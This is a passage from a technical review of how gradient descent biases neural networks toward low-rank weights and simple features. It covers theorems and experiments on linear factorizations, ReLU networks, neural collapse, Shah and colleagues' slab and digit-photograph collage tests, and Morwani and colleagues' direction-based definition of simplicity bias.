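If x = 0, both singular values are 1. The nuclear norm is then 2, its smallest possible value, and the effective rank is also 2 (with the exponential), its highest possible value. If x = 10, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the nuclear norm rises to 10.2 and the effective rank falls to 1.06. A learner that minimized the nuclear norm would choose x = 0, while one that minimized effective rank would make x as large as possible.

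Razin and Cohen proved that for about half of all random starting points, x grows without limit as the error approaches zero. When there are at least two factors, singular values cannot cross zero during training, so the determinant of the product keeps its original sign. The determinant is x times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the two off-diagonal entries. If it starts out positive, it must stay positive while the bottom-right entry shrinks toward 0 and the off-diagonal entries approach 1, which is possible only if x keeps growing. Every norm of the matrix then goes to infinity while its effective rank falls toward 1.

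This rules out any norm as a general description. It didn't strictly refute the 2017 conjecture, which assumed that training settles on a finite solution, but Li and colleagues later refuted it with a counterexample. They also proved, under some assumptions, that training two factors from vanishingly small weights amounts to searching among rank-one matrices first and allowing higher ranks only when lower ones fail.

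Rank is the better description, but it isn't exact. The theorem about the 2-by-2 matrix covers only starting points with a positive determinant, and the effect fades as the visible 0 is replaced by larger numbers. Arora and colleagues also constructed problems in which a deep factorization that starts from a multiple of the identity matrix ends with singular values 1 and 1 if it converges to a fit, although a matrix with singular values 1.5 and 0.5 fits the same measurements. The weight decay penalty on a deep network would be lower for the second matrix, so gradient descent without weight decay is not simply minimizing that penalty.

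### A small ReLU network that misses the low-rank solution

These arguments multiply the weight matrices together, which is impossible when there is a ReLU between them. A ReLU also changes what a low-rank matrix can do. Suppose two hidden units have weight vectors that point in opposite directions. Their weight matrix has rank one, but the units respond to inputs on opposite sides, so after the ReLU they can carry two independent signals.

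Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, tested whether training favours low-rank weights in ReLU networks. Their network had two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and was trained on two examples. The input vectors were between 90 and 180 degrees apart, and the target vectors pointed in different directions. There is always an exact solution with a rank-one first matrix, in which the two hidden units have opposite input weights. But Timor and colleagues proved that if gradient descent with tiny steps and small starting weights fits both examples, the first matrix ends with rank two.

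In the proof, once a hidden unit responds to only one of the examples, training can change its weights only along that example's input vector, so the weights turn toward that input. Because the inputs are less than 180 degrees apart, so are the final weight vectors, whereas rank one would require exactly 180 degrees. For a random start, the chance that the final matrix stays clearly away from rank one is at least an eighth when the inputs are near 90 degrees apart, and this guarantee rises to a half as they approach 180. In practice the chance seems to be much higher. Timor and colleagues trained the network 288 times, and none of the 79 runs that fitted the data came close to rank one.

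A linear network of the same shape tends toward low rank, so the result shows that the linear theory does not carry over to ReLU networks in general. The result is weaker evidence that shallow ReLU networks have high rank in practice, because a two-by-two matrix has rank at most two, which would be very low in a layer with hundreds of units.

### Wider shallow networks that do reach low rank

In *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) proved that training can bring the first weight matrix of a wide network with one hidden layer to rank two. They trained only that matrix and used the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The inputs had to be nearly orthogonal, meaning any two are almost at right angles. Random inputs usually satisfy this when their dimension is much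 larger than the square of the number of examples.

Under these conditions, training with infinitely small steps gives the same weight vector to all hidden units that push the output toward the same class. There are two classes, so the weight matrix has rank at most two. The decision boundary also becomes linear regardless of the rule that produced the labels, even though the network could represent far more complicated boundaries.

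This helps in some tasks, such as when each class forms one round cluster and a linear boundary is the best possible. Frei and colleagues also give a case where it fails badly. The inputs form four noisy clusters at the ends of a cross, with one class at the two ends of the horizontal bar and the other at the two ends of the vertical bar. The network fits all its training examples but gets 50% of new ones wrong, as any linear classifier must.

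This is the clearest case so far of a shallow network missing a core feature that it could have represented, and its weights also have low rank. It isn't an example of shortcut learning, because no linear feature predicts the label in this task. The network can only have separated the training examples by their random noise. The proof also doesn't show that low rank caused the failure. A weight matrix made of two pairs of opposite vectors, one pair along each bar, would also have rank two, and a leaky ReLU network with those weights can separate the clusters correctly. The network failed because its decision boundary was linear, and the same training process produced both that boundary and the low rank.

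In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) extended the rank result to gradient descent with finite steps. They grouped the weights of the units that push the output towards each class into a separate matrix and measured its stable rank. With leaky ReLU, the stable rank approaches 1, but very slowly. Halving the remaining distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps. With ordinary ReLU, they proved only that the stable rank stays below some constant. In an example with exactly orthogonal inputs, it settled at about 2.

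Photographs are not nearly orthogonal, so Frei and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden units on CIFAR-10. From the default starting weights, its stable rank never fell below 74 in a million steps. From starting weights 50 times smaller, its stable rank quickly dropped to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit. Despite this difference in rank, both runs had essentially the same training accuracy and the same accuracy on test photographs from the same source. Frei and colleagues did not test whether the two networks relied on different features.

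*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) studies how training changes the weights, rather than the final weights, in networks whose activation functions have no sharp corner. For a network with one hidden layer and K outputs, the paper proves a bound on how much the first weight matrix can move outside a fixed set of 2K directions. The starting weights and the first gradient determine these directions. In an experiment with 32 input dimensions and four classes, the weights barely moved in the 24 first-layer directions outside this set with a smooth activation, but moved noticeably more with ReLU.

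The proof applies only with a fixed second layer, squared error, and inputs rescaled so their coordinates are uncorrelated. But experiments with deeper networks and several common optimizers showed the same pattern. As in lazy training, the final weights can still have high rank. The number of active directions depends on the number of outputs, not on how many directions the task needs.

Whether a network learns shortcuts may depend more on which directions are active than on how many. When the starting weights are tiny and the activation is smooth, the first gradient mostly reflects the correlations between inputs and labels. The active directions should then align with features that predict the label linearly, which are often shortcuts. Xu and colleagues did not test this.

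### Deep ReLU networks

For deep ReLU networks Timor and colleagues have a positive result. Suppose that a network with k weight matrices can fit the data, and that no matrix in it has a norm above B (the norm here is the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Now take a deeper network with k′ matrices and find the fit with the smallest total squared weights. For each matrix in that fit, divide the largest singular value by the norm. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and smaller otherwise. Averaged over the layers, it is at least

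(1/B)^(k/k′).

With k = 2 and B = 3, the guaranteed average is 0.58 for four matrices, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 3. For twenty matrices, it is 0.90, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 1.2. The guarantee is therefore weak for shallow networks and strong only when the network is much deeper than the task requires.

The argument resembles the one for weight decay in linear networks. A deep network can copy the shallow solution in its first few layers and then pass the answer through a long chain of layers with one active unit each. Each matrix in the chain has rank one, and the chain adds little to the total weight norm. The minimum-norm solution can't have a larger norm than this network, so few of its layers can have high rank. For classifiers, the chain needs two units per layer because a single ReLU cannot pass on both positive and negative scores, so the bound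 on stable rank is about two.

Both theorems describe the best solution. Weight decay pushes toward small weights, and training a classifier for a long time pushes toward a wide margin, but neither is certain to reach that solution in a ReLU network. The theorems also concern an average over layers, so a few layers could keep a high rank.

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, asked the same question about the function that a network computes instead of its weight matrices. This requires a definition of rank for nonlinear functions, and Jacot gives two:

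- The Jacobian rank. A ReLU network is linear in a small region around almost every input, so it acts there like a matrix. The Jacobian rank is the highest rank of any of these matrices.
- The bottleneck rank. This is the smallest number k such that the function can be computed in two stages with only k numbers passing from the first to the second.

Jacot proved that as depth grows without limit, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a function, divided by the depth, lies between the function's Jacobian rank and its bottleneck rank. For a linear function, both equal the ordinary rank. The upper bound comes from the same kind of chain, in which the first stage reduces the input to k numbers and each middle layer only passes them on, adding k to the sum of squared weights.

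A function of bottleneck rank one can fit any finite training set by projecting the inputs onto a line where no two of them coincide, then mapping each point on the line to its correct output. For a fixed training set, the optimal solution under weight decay therefore approaches rank one as depth increases, even if the true function has a higher rank. Linear networks do not have this problem, because most data sets have no rank-one linear fit. Jacot also showed that more data increase the penalty for fitting with too low a rank, and argued that the optimum has the right rank at a middle range of depths.

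In principle, this is how too much depth could make a network ignore something it needs. But neither of Jacot's two ranks can exceed the number of outputs. In a two-class network with a single output score, both ranks are at most one whichever feature the network uses, so a preference for low rank in either sense cannot favour the shortcut.

### Low rank against neural collapse

Low rank can have more effect when there are many classes. Late in training, classifiers often show neural collapse, in which the embeddings of all training examples in a class gather at one point and the points for different classes are equally spaced. Equal spacing requires about as many dimensions as there are classes. If weight decay favours low rank, it might favour crowding these points into fewer dimensions.

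Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, studied a simplified model in which the early part of the network can produce any vectors and only the last few layers are represented explicitly. Weight decay applies to those layers and to the vectors. For three layers and at least ten classes, or at least four layers and at least six classes, they constructed solutions with a lower total loss than neural collapse in all the layers.

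With ten classes, the construction needs only five coordinates in the middle layers, because five coordinates form ten different pairs. Each class gets its own pair, and its vector is nonzero only in those two coordinates. The ten vectors therefore span five dimensions instead of ten. The last ReLU then expands them to ten dimensions, so the network can still fit all the labels. In general, the rank in the middle layers grows with the square root of the number of classes.

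Gathering each class at a single point is still optimal in the last layer, and only the equal spacing is not. In experiments on the simplified model and on two standard image datasets, gradient descent found low-rank solutions, especially with strong weight decay, a high learning rate or a narrow network. Weak weight decay, a low learning rate or a wide network led to higher rank, and often to full collapse.

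Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, reached a similar conclusion for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They mostly used linear layers in the part of the network they modelled explicitly. They proved that in the best solution for a very deep network with weak enough weight decay, at most two singular values of the output matrix remain significant, whatever the number of classes. Two dimensions are enough because the classes can sit at different points around a circle, where each class gets its highest score from its own direction.

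Garrod and Keating proved that with weak weight decay, some collapsed solutions are stable enough for training to settle there, meaning that small changes to the weights do not lower the loss (to second order). They also found that as a network gets wider, the set of collapsed solutions gains dimensions faster than the set of low-rank ones. They offer this as a heuristic explanation, not a proof, of why real networks so often show collapse. It runs against a simple reading of Huh and colleagues' volume conjecture, since here the solutions that take up more of the weight space have the higher rank.

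According to both papers, collapse is not generally the best solution in deep models with many classes, but it is still an open question when training reaches a better one. With only two classes the conflict disappears, because collapse already fits into two dimensions and, as Súkeník and colleagues note, is optimal at any depth in their model.

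## One-hidden-layer networks that used only the simplest feature

Shah and colleagues built tasks that, unlike those in the rank experiments, give a network a choice between an easy feature and a harder one. In most of these tasks, each feature alone predicts every label correctly, but some features require a more complicated boundary than others. A network could use any one feature or all of them together.

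### Slab data

Each input in the main experiments combines 50 features, each a single number. A feature's complexity is the number of thresholds needed to separate the two classes. A linear feature needs one threshold, because its positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and its negative examples between −1 and −0.1. A k-slab feature needs k − 1, because the classes occupy k alternating bands.

The bands are symmetric around zero, so a slab feature has no linear correlation with the label even though it determines the label completely. In the 5-slab and 7-slab features, both classes also have the same variance, so the square of the feature is uncorrelated with the label too. This makes these features unusually hard to detect for any learner that starts with simple correlations.

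One data set has one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. Another has one five-slab feature and 49 seven-slab features, which tests whether networks rely on the simplest feature available even when it isn't linear. Shah and colleagues randomly rotated all the inputs so that a network couldn't detect a feature from a single input coordinate.

They then applied the randomization test to fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks with one or two layers, scrambling either the simplest feature or all the complex ones. They measured the result by AUC, which is 1 if a network scores every positive example above every negative one, and about 0.5 if its scores are no better than chance. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51 on both data sets. Scrambling all 49 complex features left it at 1.00 and barely changed the raw scores.

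The networks had enough capacity and data to learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slab features. But when the linear feature was present, a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units used only that feature, even with 249 slab features also available.

Other changes to the training also made no difference. The team tried four activation functions with three optimizers, as well as dropout (switching off random units during training), weight decay, and initial weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size.

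Training a network to use slab features first only partly kept it from relying on a linear feature. The team took a network that already classified perfectly with slab features, mixed its weights with random ones, and continued training on data that included a linear feature. When random weights made up at least half of the mixture, the network ended up using only the linear feature. Even the unmixed network began to use the linear feature as well, although the slab features were already sufficient.

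The trained networks were easy to fool. On the data with one linear feature, Shah and colleagues found a single small change that flipped the answer for many inputs at once, and 99.6% of that change lay along the linear feature. The fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks were all vulnerable to essentially the same change. Earlier theory about linear classifiers might suggest a different outcome, because gradient descent on those classifiers finds the boundary with the widest margin. With slab data, the widest margin requires using all the features together, since an attacker would then have to change many of them to flip the answer.

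None of these networks measurably used the complex features, so one hidden layer was enough to produce a strong bias in these experiments. The experiments can't show whether more layers would strengthen the bias, because it was already at the extreme.

### Why gradients favour the linear feature

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem for a simplified data set. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and d inputs. The first input is linear and equals the label. The second is a 3-slab feature, which is 0 for negative examples and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, for positive ones. The other d − 2 inputs are random noise. The theorem has these conditions:

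- The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units. Its output weights are fixed at 1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only the first weight matrix.
- The first-layer weights start out very small, with variance 1/(dk log⁴ d).
- The number of training examples is at least of order d². The network can be very wide, with k up to roughly d².
- Training uses large batches and the hinge loss, which is zero for an example once its score has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

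After a constant number of steps, the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, with probability approaching one as d grows. Each unit's weight on the linear input is then about 2/√k in size. Its weight on the slab input is at most of order 1/(√(dk) log d), so the linear weight is larger by a factor that grows at least as fast as √d.

The reason is visible in the gradient. While the hinge loss is still above zero for every example, each training step moves a unit's weight on an input in proportion to the average of y times that input. Only examples that activate the unit count toward the average. There are three kinds of example:

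| Type of example | Share of the data | Linear input x₁ | Slab input x₂ | y · x₁ | y · x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, right band | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, left band | 1/4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Negative | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every active example pushes the linear weight in the same direction. For the slab weight, negative examples contribute nothing, and the two kinds of positive example cancel unless the unit already responds to one more than the other. The push on the slab weight is proportional to

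Φ((w₁ + w₂)/n) − Φ((w₁ − w₂)/n).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the unit's weights on the linear and slab inputs, n is the overall size of its noise weights, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The push is zero when w₂ is zero and tiny when w₂ is tiny.

The linear weight soon grows much larger than the others, which further weakens the gradient on the slab weight. Units with a positive output weight become active on almost all positive examples, where the two slab values cancel. Units with a negative output weight become active almost only on negative examples, where the slab input is zero. To use the slab, the network would need some units that respond to the right band and others that respond to the left, but by this point training does almost nothing to separate them.

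Strictly, the theorem applies only to enormous inputs, because its constants require d to be greater than e⁸⁰⁰ even with the largest step size the proof allows. The network also has no constant terms, so the slab input alone would give negative examples a score of exactly zero, on the boundary between the classes. The theorem describes the network just before the hinge loss reaches zero, so it does not cover long training with a loss that never reaches zero. It is most useful for explaining the mechanism. The experiments with 50 inputs are better evidence about networks that could have learned either feature.

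### When the simple feature is less accurate

A network that uses one perfect feature and ignores another loses no accuracy on ordinary test data. To test whether the preference for the simplest feature could reduce accuracy, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature unreliable. For a tenth of the examples, they set its value to a random number near zero, unrelated to the label, so a rule based on it alone could be at most 95% accurate. Each of the other 49 features, all 7-slabs, still predicted every label.

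The networks had one or two hidden layers with 100, 200 or 300 units per layer, each trained with the best of 180 settings. Their test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and scrambling the linear feature reduced it to about 50%. The same kinds of network reached about 100% when trained on the slabs alone.

The networks relied on the linear feature more than the data justify, because the best classifier for this task makes no errors. Their accuracy on the training examples was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear feature alone allows. They must have fitted many of the unreliable examples by memorizing their quirks, since a rule based on the slabs would also have worked on the test data.

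The networks may have relied on the linear feature partly because they had too few useful examples for learning the better ones. The linear feature determines the labels of about 36,000 of the 40,000 training examples. Once a network has learned it, only the remaining 4,000 or so still provide much training signal for learning anything else. The slab-only control shows that 40,000 examples are enough to learn a 7-slab feature, but not that 4,000 are. If they aren't, the preference for the linear feature still causes the errors, but by leaving too few useful examples to learn the better features. Marty and colleagues likewise expect more training data to move networks from simple shortcuts to complex features.

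Averaging several networks did not overcome their reliance on the simplest feature. Shah and colleagues repeated the test with half of the linear values made uninformative, which limits a linear rule to 75% accuracy. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75% because the networks had learned the same rule and made the same mistakes. When all the features were equally complex 5-slabs, different networks learned different features, and an ensemble of ten improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

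### Digits joined to photographs

Shah and colleagues also tested the preference on images. They made collages by placing a handwritten digit from the MNIST data set above a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. They trained four standard deep networks on these collages, including ResNet50 and DenseNet121.

Scrambling the photographs left the AUC at 1.00 for all four networks, while scrambling the digits reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.53. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave nearly the same results. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (May 2026) repeated the test on two models and found the same pattern. Accuracy was about 99.9% with the photographs scrambled and about 48% with the digits scrambled.

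GoogLeNet, another of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to separate the cars from the trucks using the photographs alone. The digits were therefore slightly more predictive in practice, as well as much easier to use. This small advantage can't explain why the networks made no use of the photographs at all, but it means the collages don't separate predictivity from availability as cleanly as the slabs do.

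Collages also differ from ordinary photographs in ways that may exaggerate the effect. The two halves are related only through the label, each has a fixed position, and the digit always predicts the label correctly. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) criticizes earlier measures of simplicity bias more generally for depending on carefully controlled data sets. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings apply more widely.

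### Low-frequency shortcuts in texture images

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from ordinary images in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*. They studied images in which fine patterns matter more than an object's outline, such as tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. A standard transformation splits each image into components, from low frequencies (broad, smooth changes in brightness or colour) to high frequencies (fine detail). The lowest frequencies mostly carry background properties such as shading and camera effects. "Simple" here refers to the frequency of an image component, not the number of pieces in a boundary.

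ResNet-50 relied heavily on the lowest frequencies. Şirin and colleagues trained new networks after removing some of these frequencies from both the training and test images. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images rose by up to 10 percentage points, whereas it should have fallen if the low frequencies were only useful information. For 40 kinds of ground surface, removing the four lowest components raised average accuracy over six training settings with SGD from 69% to 77%. On tissue samples, accuracy rose from 84% to 88%.

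This resembles the slab experiment with an unreliable linear feature. The finer detail was enough for higher accuracy, but the networks didn't fully use it when the smooth background was present. They lost more accuracy when conditions changed. Simulated fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, lowered accuracy by up to 70 points for networks trained on the full images. Removing low frequencies recovered up to 40 points.

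Removing low frequencies didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, where object shape matters more, it raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. On galaxy and satellite images, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about one point but raised it on corrupted ones. On fabrics, it helped two convolutional networks but hurt two vision transformers, which process an image as separate patches. CLIP's accuracy on ground surfaces also fell sharply. Where accuracy fell, the low frequencies carried information that the rest of the image couldn't replace.

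Şirin and colleagues also rescaled the pixel values after each removal. Because low frequencies carry most of the variation in an image, the rescaling gave fine detail larger values than before. The new networks may have improved because they no longer had an easy shortcut, because the detail was easier to extract, or both. Rescaling the detail while keeping the low frequencies would help separate these explanations.

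### Whether the bias depends on the activation function

Gradients may not be the only reason networks prefer the simplest feature. Şirin and colleagues describe a measurement by Chiang and colleagues on the kind of example that Shah's team used. The simple solution took up about a million times as much of the weight space as the complex one, so even a search without gradients would probably find the simple one first.

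How much of a network's parameter space simple solutions take up depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many small networks and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways: how rapidly the output varies across the input space, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate the function, and how well a list of its outputs compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

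Random ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections kept complexity low, and width had no effect. In these tests, adding layers never made the functions simpler, even though it lowers the rank of random networks' embeddings.

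In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different activation function could change which feature a trained network uses. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 32 units on collages of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, this time with ten classes. With ReLU, accuracy was no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph matched the label.

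They then learned new activation functions from data, each a curve made of about 50 or more straight segments. An inner loop trained a network from random weights with the curve held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve the network's accuracy on separate validation images. Two versions of the experiment used the same training collages, in which the digit and the photograph each predicted the label. In the validation images, only the digit predicted the label in one version, and only the photograph did in the other.

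The two curves steered training toward different halves of the collage, so the preference for digits is not inevitable under gradient descent. However, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs where no digit revealed the answer. With enough training, the networks also went back to relying mainly on the simple features, so the result depended on stopping early. The difference was less distinct in a similar experiment with digits and photographs of house numbers.

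The method also needs validation images that show which half is the core feature, so in practice someone would already have to know about the shortcut. Using those images, the search could choose a curve that suits photographs in particular, which would not necessarily make a network less biased toward simple features in general.

Shah and colleagues had found that switching between ReLU, leaky ReLU, a trainable variant of leaky ReLU and tanh made no difference. The two results are compatible because these four functions are smooth or nearly straight over most of their range, while the learned activation functions could take almost any shape. Tanh is almost linear when its inputs are small. Changing the activation function can change the preference, but switching among the usual ones may not.

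### What these experiments imply about rank

Shah and colleagues did not measure the rank of the weights or the embeddings in their experiments. Their theorem does imply that the first weight matrix is close to a matrix of rank one, because every hidden unit ends up with nearly all its weight on the linear input. The matrix's stable rank approaches 1 as d grows. Its effective rank could still be high if computed without squaring the singular values, because the many small singular values from the noise weights can then add up to more than the one large value.

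But a network that used only a slab feature could also have a first weight matrix of rank one, so low-rank weights can't explain why the trained network used only the simplest feature.

Embeddings could matter more in a network with one hidden layer, because it has no later layers to compress a complicated feature into one direction. If its embeddings varied along a single direction through zero, its output could only rise or only fall along a feature. That is enough for a linear feature, but a slab feature needs the output to both rise and fall, which takes at least two directions. A preference for low-rank embeddings could therefore favour the linear feature. However, a difference of a few directions may be too small to matter in a layer of hundreds of units, and these experiments did not test it.

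The tests with different initial weights provide a little indirect evidence about the weight matrices. In Frei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, larger initial weights left the first matrix with a much higher stable rank. If the same is true of the slab networks, rank varied considerably between the runs that Shah and colleagues started at a tenth and at ten times the usual weight size. The networks relied entirely on the linear feature in both sets of runs.

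Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on the collages in successive rounds, and used the leading singular directions of the trained networks' weights to constrain later rounds so that new networks would learn something different. The middle layers of networks from later rounds contained substantially more information about the photographs than those from early rounds. This links the digit shortcut to particular directions in the weights, but it doesn't show that having few such directions caused the shortcut. In a further image classification test, ensembles trained this way did no better than ensembles of ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting points.

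## Small classifiers that depended on a few input directions

Shah's team could swap features one at a time because they had built the data and knew which features it contained. The features in ordinary photographs aren't known in advance, so Morwani and colleagues defined simplicity bias by directions in the input space, which exist in any data set. They looked for this bias in networks with one hidden layer and also tracked the effective rank of the weights, so their study connects low rank to ignored features more directly than the work described so far.

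### A definition based on directions

The definition splits each input into a part that lies along a few chosen directions and a remainder. The number of chosen directions must be far smaller than the input's dimension. The model must almost always give an example the same label after its remainder is swapped for another example's. A separate model trained only on the remainders must also be almost as accurate as the original.

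A model that relied on a few directions would meet this definition whether those directions carried the core feature or a shortcut.

A single direction can also combine several features. Suppose three inputs each equal the label, 1 or −1, and a linear classifier gives them weights of 3, 2 and 2. The classifier takes a majority vote, because any two inputs outweigh the third, but its output depends only on the direction (3, 2, 2). Removing this direction leaves inputs of −4/17, 3/17 and 3/17 times the label, so a second classifier could still predict the label perfectly from what remains. If the data also contain many irrelevant inputs, the majority vote meets the definition even though it uses all three features.

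### Which feature a very wide network ends up using

Morwani and colleagues' main theorem avoids this ambiguity because each feature is a separate input. The inputs are independent given the label, meaning that once the label is known, the value of one input gives no information about the others. The theorem has these further conditions:

- One input, x₁, separates the classes linearly. Its values start at γ for positive examples and at −γ for negative ones and extend away from zero, and γ is at least 1.
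- None of the other inputs separates the classes linearly. Each can be 0 for negative examples and either 1 or −1 for positive ones.
- At least one of these other inputs still determines the label, through a non-linear boundary.
- The network has one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units and starts in the rich regime.
- Training takes infinitely small steps on the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the whole distribution of examples, and it converges.

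The trained network then uses only x₁, however many of the other inputs could have predicted the label.

The proof builds on the classifier's margin, which is its score on the example it handles worst, counted as positive if the label is right. Larger weights give larger scores, so a fair comparison of margins holds the overall size of the weights fixed. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) had shown that if training converges for a network of this kind, it reaches the classifier with the largest possible margin, but left open whether training does converge.

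Morwani and colleagues worked out what that classifier is for their data:

f(x) = [ReLU(γx₁ + 1) − ReLU(1 − γx₁)] / (4√(1 + γ²)).

The classifier has only two kinds of hidden unit, one for each class. Both have zero weight on every input except x₁, so the first weight matrix has rank one.

The proof that no other network has a larger margin uses a weighted set of difficult examples. Half the weight is on a negative example whose non-linear inputs are all 0. The other half is shared by positive examples containing every combination of 1 and −1 in those inputs. A classifier's worst score cannot exceed its weighted average score on this set. That average is a sum over hidden units, so it is enough to find the best possible unit.

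A unit with a fixed total weight can put weight on a non-linear input only by reducing its weight on x₁ or its constant term. If the unit is active on all the positive examples, the non-linear input raises the unit's output as often as it lowers it, so the average gain is zero. The ReLU can cut off some of the decreases, which leaves a small gain, but the proof shows that this gain never offsets the loss from reducing the other weights. A similar cancellation kept the slab weights small in Shah's theorem, though that theorem covers a finite network after a few large steps, while this one covers the end state of an infinitely wide network.

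The margin depends only on the worst example, so the theorem's result doesn't depend on how common each example is. One of the non-linear inputs could be strongly correlated with the label, for example near 1 for 99% of positive examples and near −1 for the rest, and the final network would still ignore it. A real network might use such an input for a long time before approaching this limit. With many inputs, the set of difficult examples is also far larger than any real training set, so a network trained on finite data might achieve a larger margin by using other inputs.

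The condition on γ also favors the linear input, whose values for the two classes are at least 2 apart, while the values of any one non-linear input are at most 1 apart. The theorem does not cover cases where the linear input is much smaller.

### Tests on photographs

Morwani and colleagues passed each photograph through ResNet-50, a deep network already trained on ImageNet, to get 2,048 numbers. They kept ResNet-50 frozen and trained a small classifier, or head, on these numbers. For most of the data sets, the head had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units.

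The binary Imagenette data set contains photographs from two of Imagenette's ten classes, tench (a fish) and English springer spaniels. Waterbirds contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. The bird is the core feature, and the background is a shortcut feature because it matches the bird in most of the training pictures.

The last two columns of the table give the randomized accuracies that Morwani and colleagues reported in the first version of the paper. One column gives the accuracy after they replaced everything outside the chosen directions with values from another picture, and the other gives the accuracy after they replaced only the part along those directions.

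| Data and regime | Directions | Accuracy (%) | Everything else swapped | Chosen directions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette, rich | 1 | 93.05 | 89.94 | 49.53 |
| Waterbirds, rich | 3 | 91.88 | 91.47 | 62.51 |
| Imagenette, rich | 10 | 79.52 | 75.89 | 9.33 |
| Binary Imagenette, lazy | 1 | 92.75 | 90.07 | 52.09 |
| Waterbirds, lazy | 6 | 90.46 | 89.67 | 62.44 |
| Imagenette, lazy | 15 | 79.97 | 68.25 | 11.92 |

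On binary Imagenette in the rich regime, one of the 2,048 input directions was enough for almost all of the head's accuracy, and swapping that direction reduced accuracy to chance. The 62.51% for Waterbirds is also close to chance. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so predictions copied from an unrelated picture would still be right about 65% of the time.

The NeurIPS version reports the share of predicted labels that changed instead of these accuracies. In the rich regime, swapping everything outside the chosen directions changed 6.35% of labels on binary Imagenette and 6.78% on Waterbirds. Swapping the chosen directions changed 47.02% and 35.96%, respectively. These figures are consistent with the earlier accuracies because some of the changes corrected mistakes and so did not lower accuracy.

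Swapping the remainder changed the raw scores by 29% of their size on binary Imagenette and by 25% on Waterbirds, so the heads did not ignore it completely. The published definition requires only that the label stay the same, but the first version required the output itself to stay nearly the same, which these results hardly satisfy.

The heads in the rich regime may have needed so few directions simply because they were close to linear. A linear classifier with one output depends on one direction, and one with ten outputs depends on at most ten. The heads likewise needed one direction for two classes and ten for ten classes. Morwani and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier to the labels that the Waterbirds head assigned across its top two directions, and it matched about 97% of them, which supports this explanation.

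A near-linear head is to be expected here. Tench and springer spaniels are both ImageNet classes, so ResNet-50's training had already pushed it to produce features that separate them linearly. A shallow network trained on raw pixels would differ from this head because it would have to build its own features. The experiment is most relevant to the common practice of training a small classifier on top of a large pretrained network, and it suggests that such a classifier may leave useful features unused.

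### High-rank weights with the same dependence

In the rich regime, the effective rank of the first weight matrix fell sharply during training, roughly as the theorem predicts. Morwani and colleagues could therefore use the matrix's leading singular directions as the chosen directions in their tests. In the lazy regime, the effective rank stayed high, and the singular directions did not help.

The directions for the lazy heads came instead from a search. With the head fixed, the search sought a small set of directions such that the part of each input along them produced the right label and the remainder produced an output that favoured no class. On binary Imagenette, this yielded a single direction that mattered about as much as the one in the rich regime. The lazy heads' output depended on few input directions even though their weights had high effective rank, so this kind of simplicity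 bias does not require low-rank weights.

A small example shows how this can happen. Take a network with two inputs and four hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The first two terms add up to x₁ + x₂ and the last two to x₁ − x₂, so the output is 2x₁ and x₂ has no effect. But the first weight matrix has two equal singular values, so its effective rank is the highest possible with two inputs. The hidden units depend on x₂, and the output layer cancels that dependence.

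The converse does hold. If the first weight matrix has rank k, the network can depend on at most k directions of its input, though the directions it discards do not necessarily contain anything useful.

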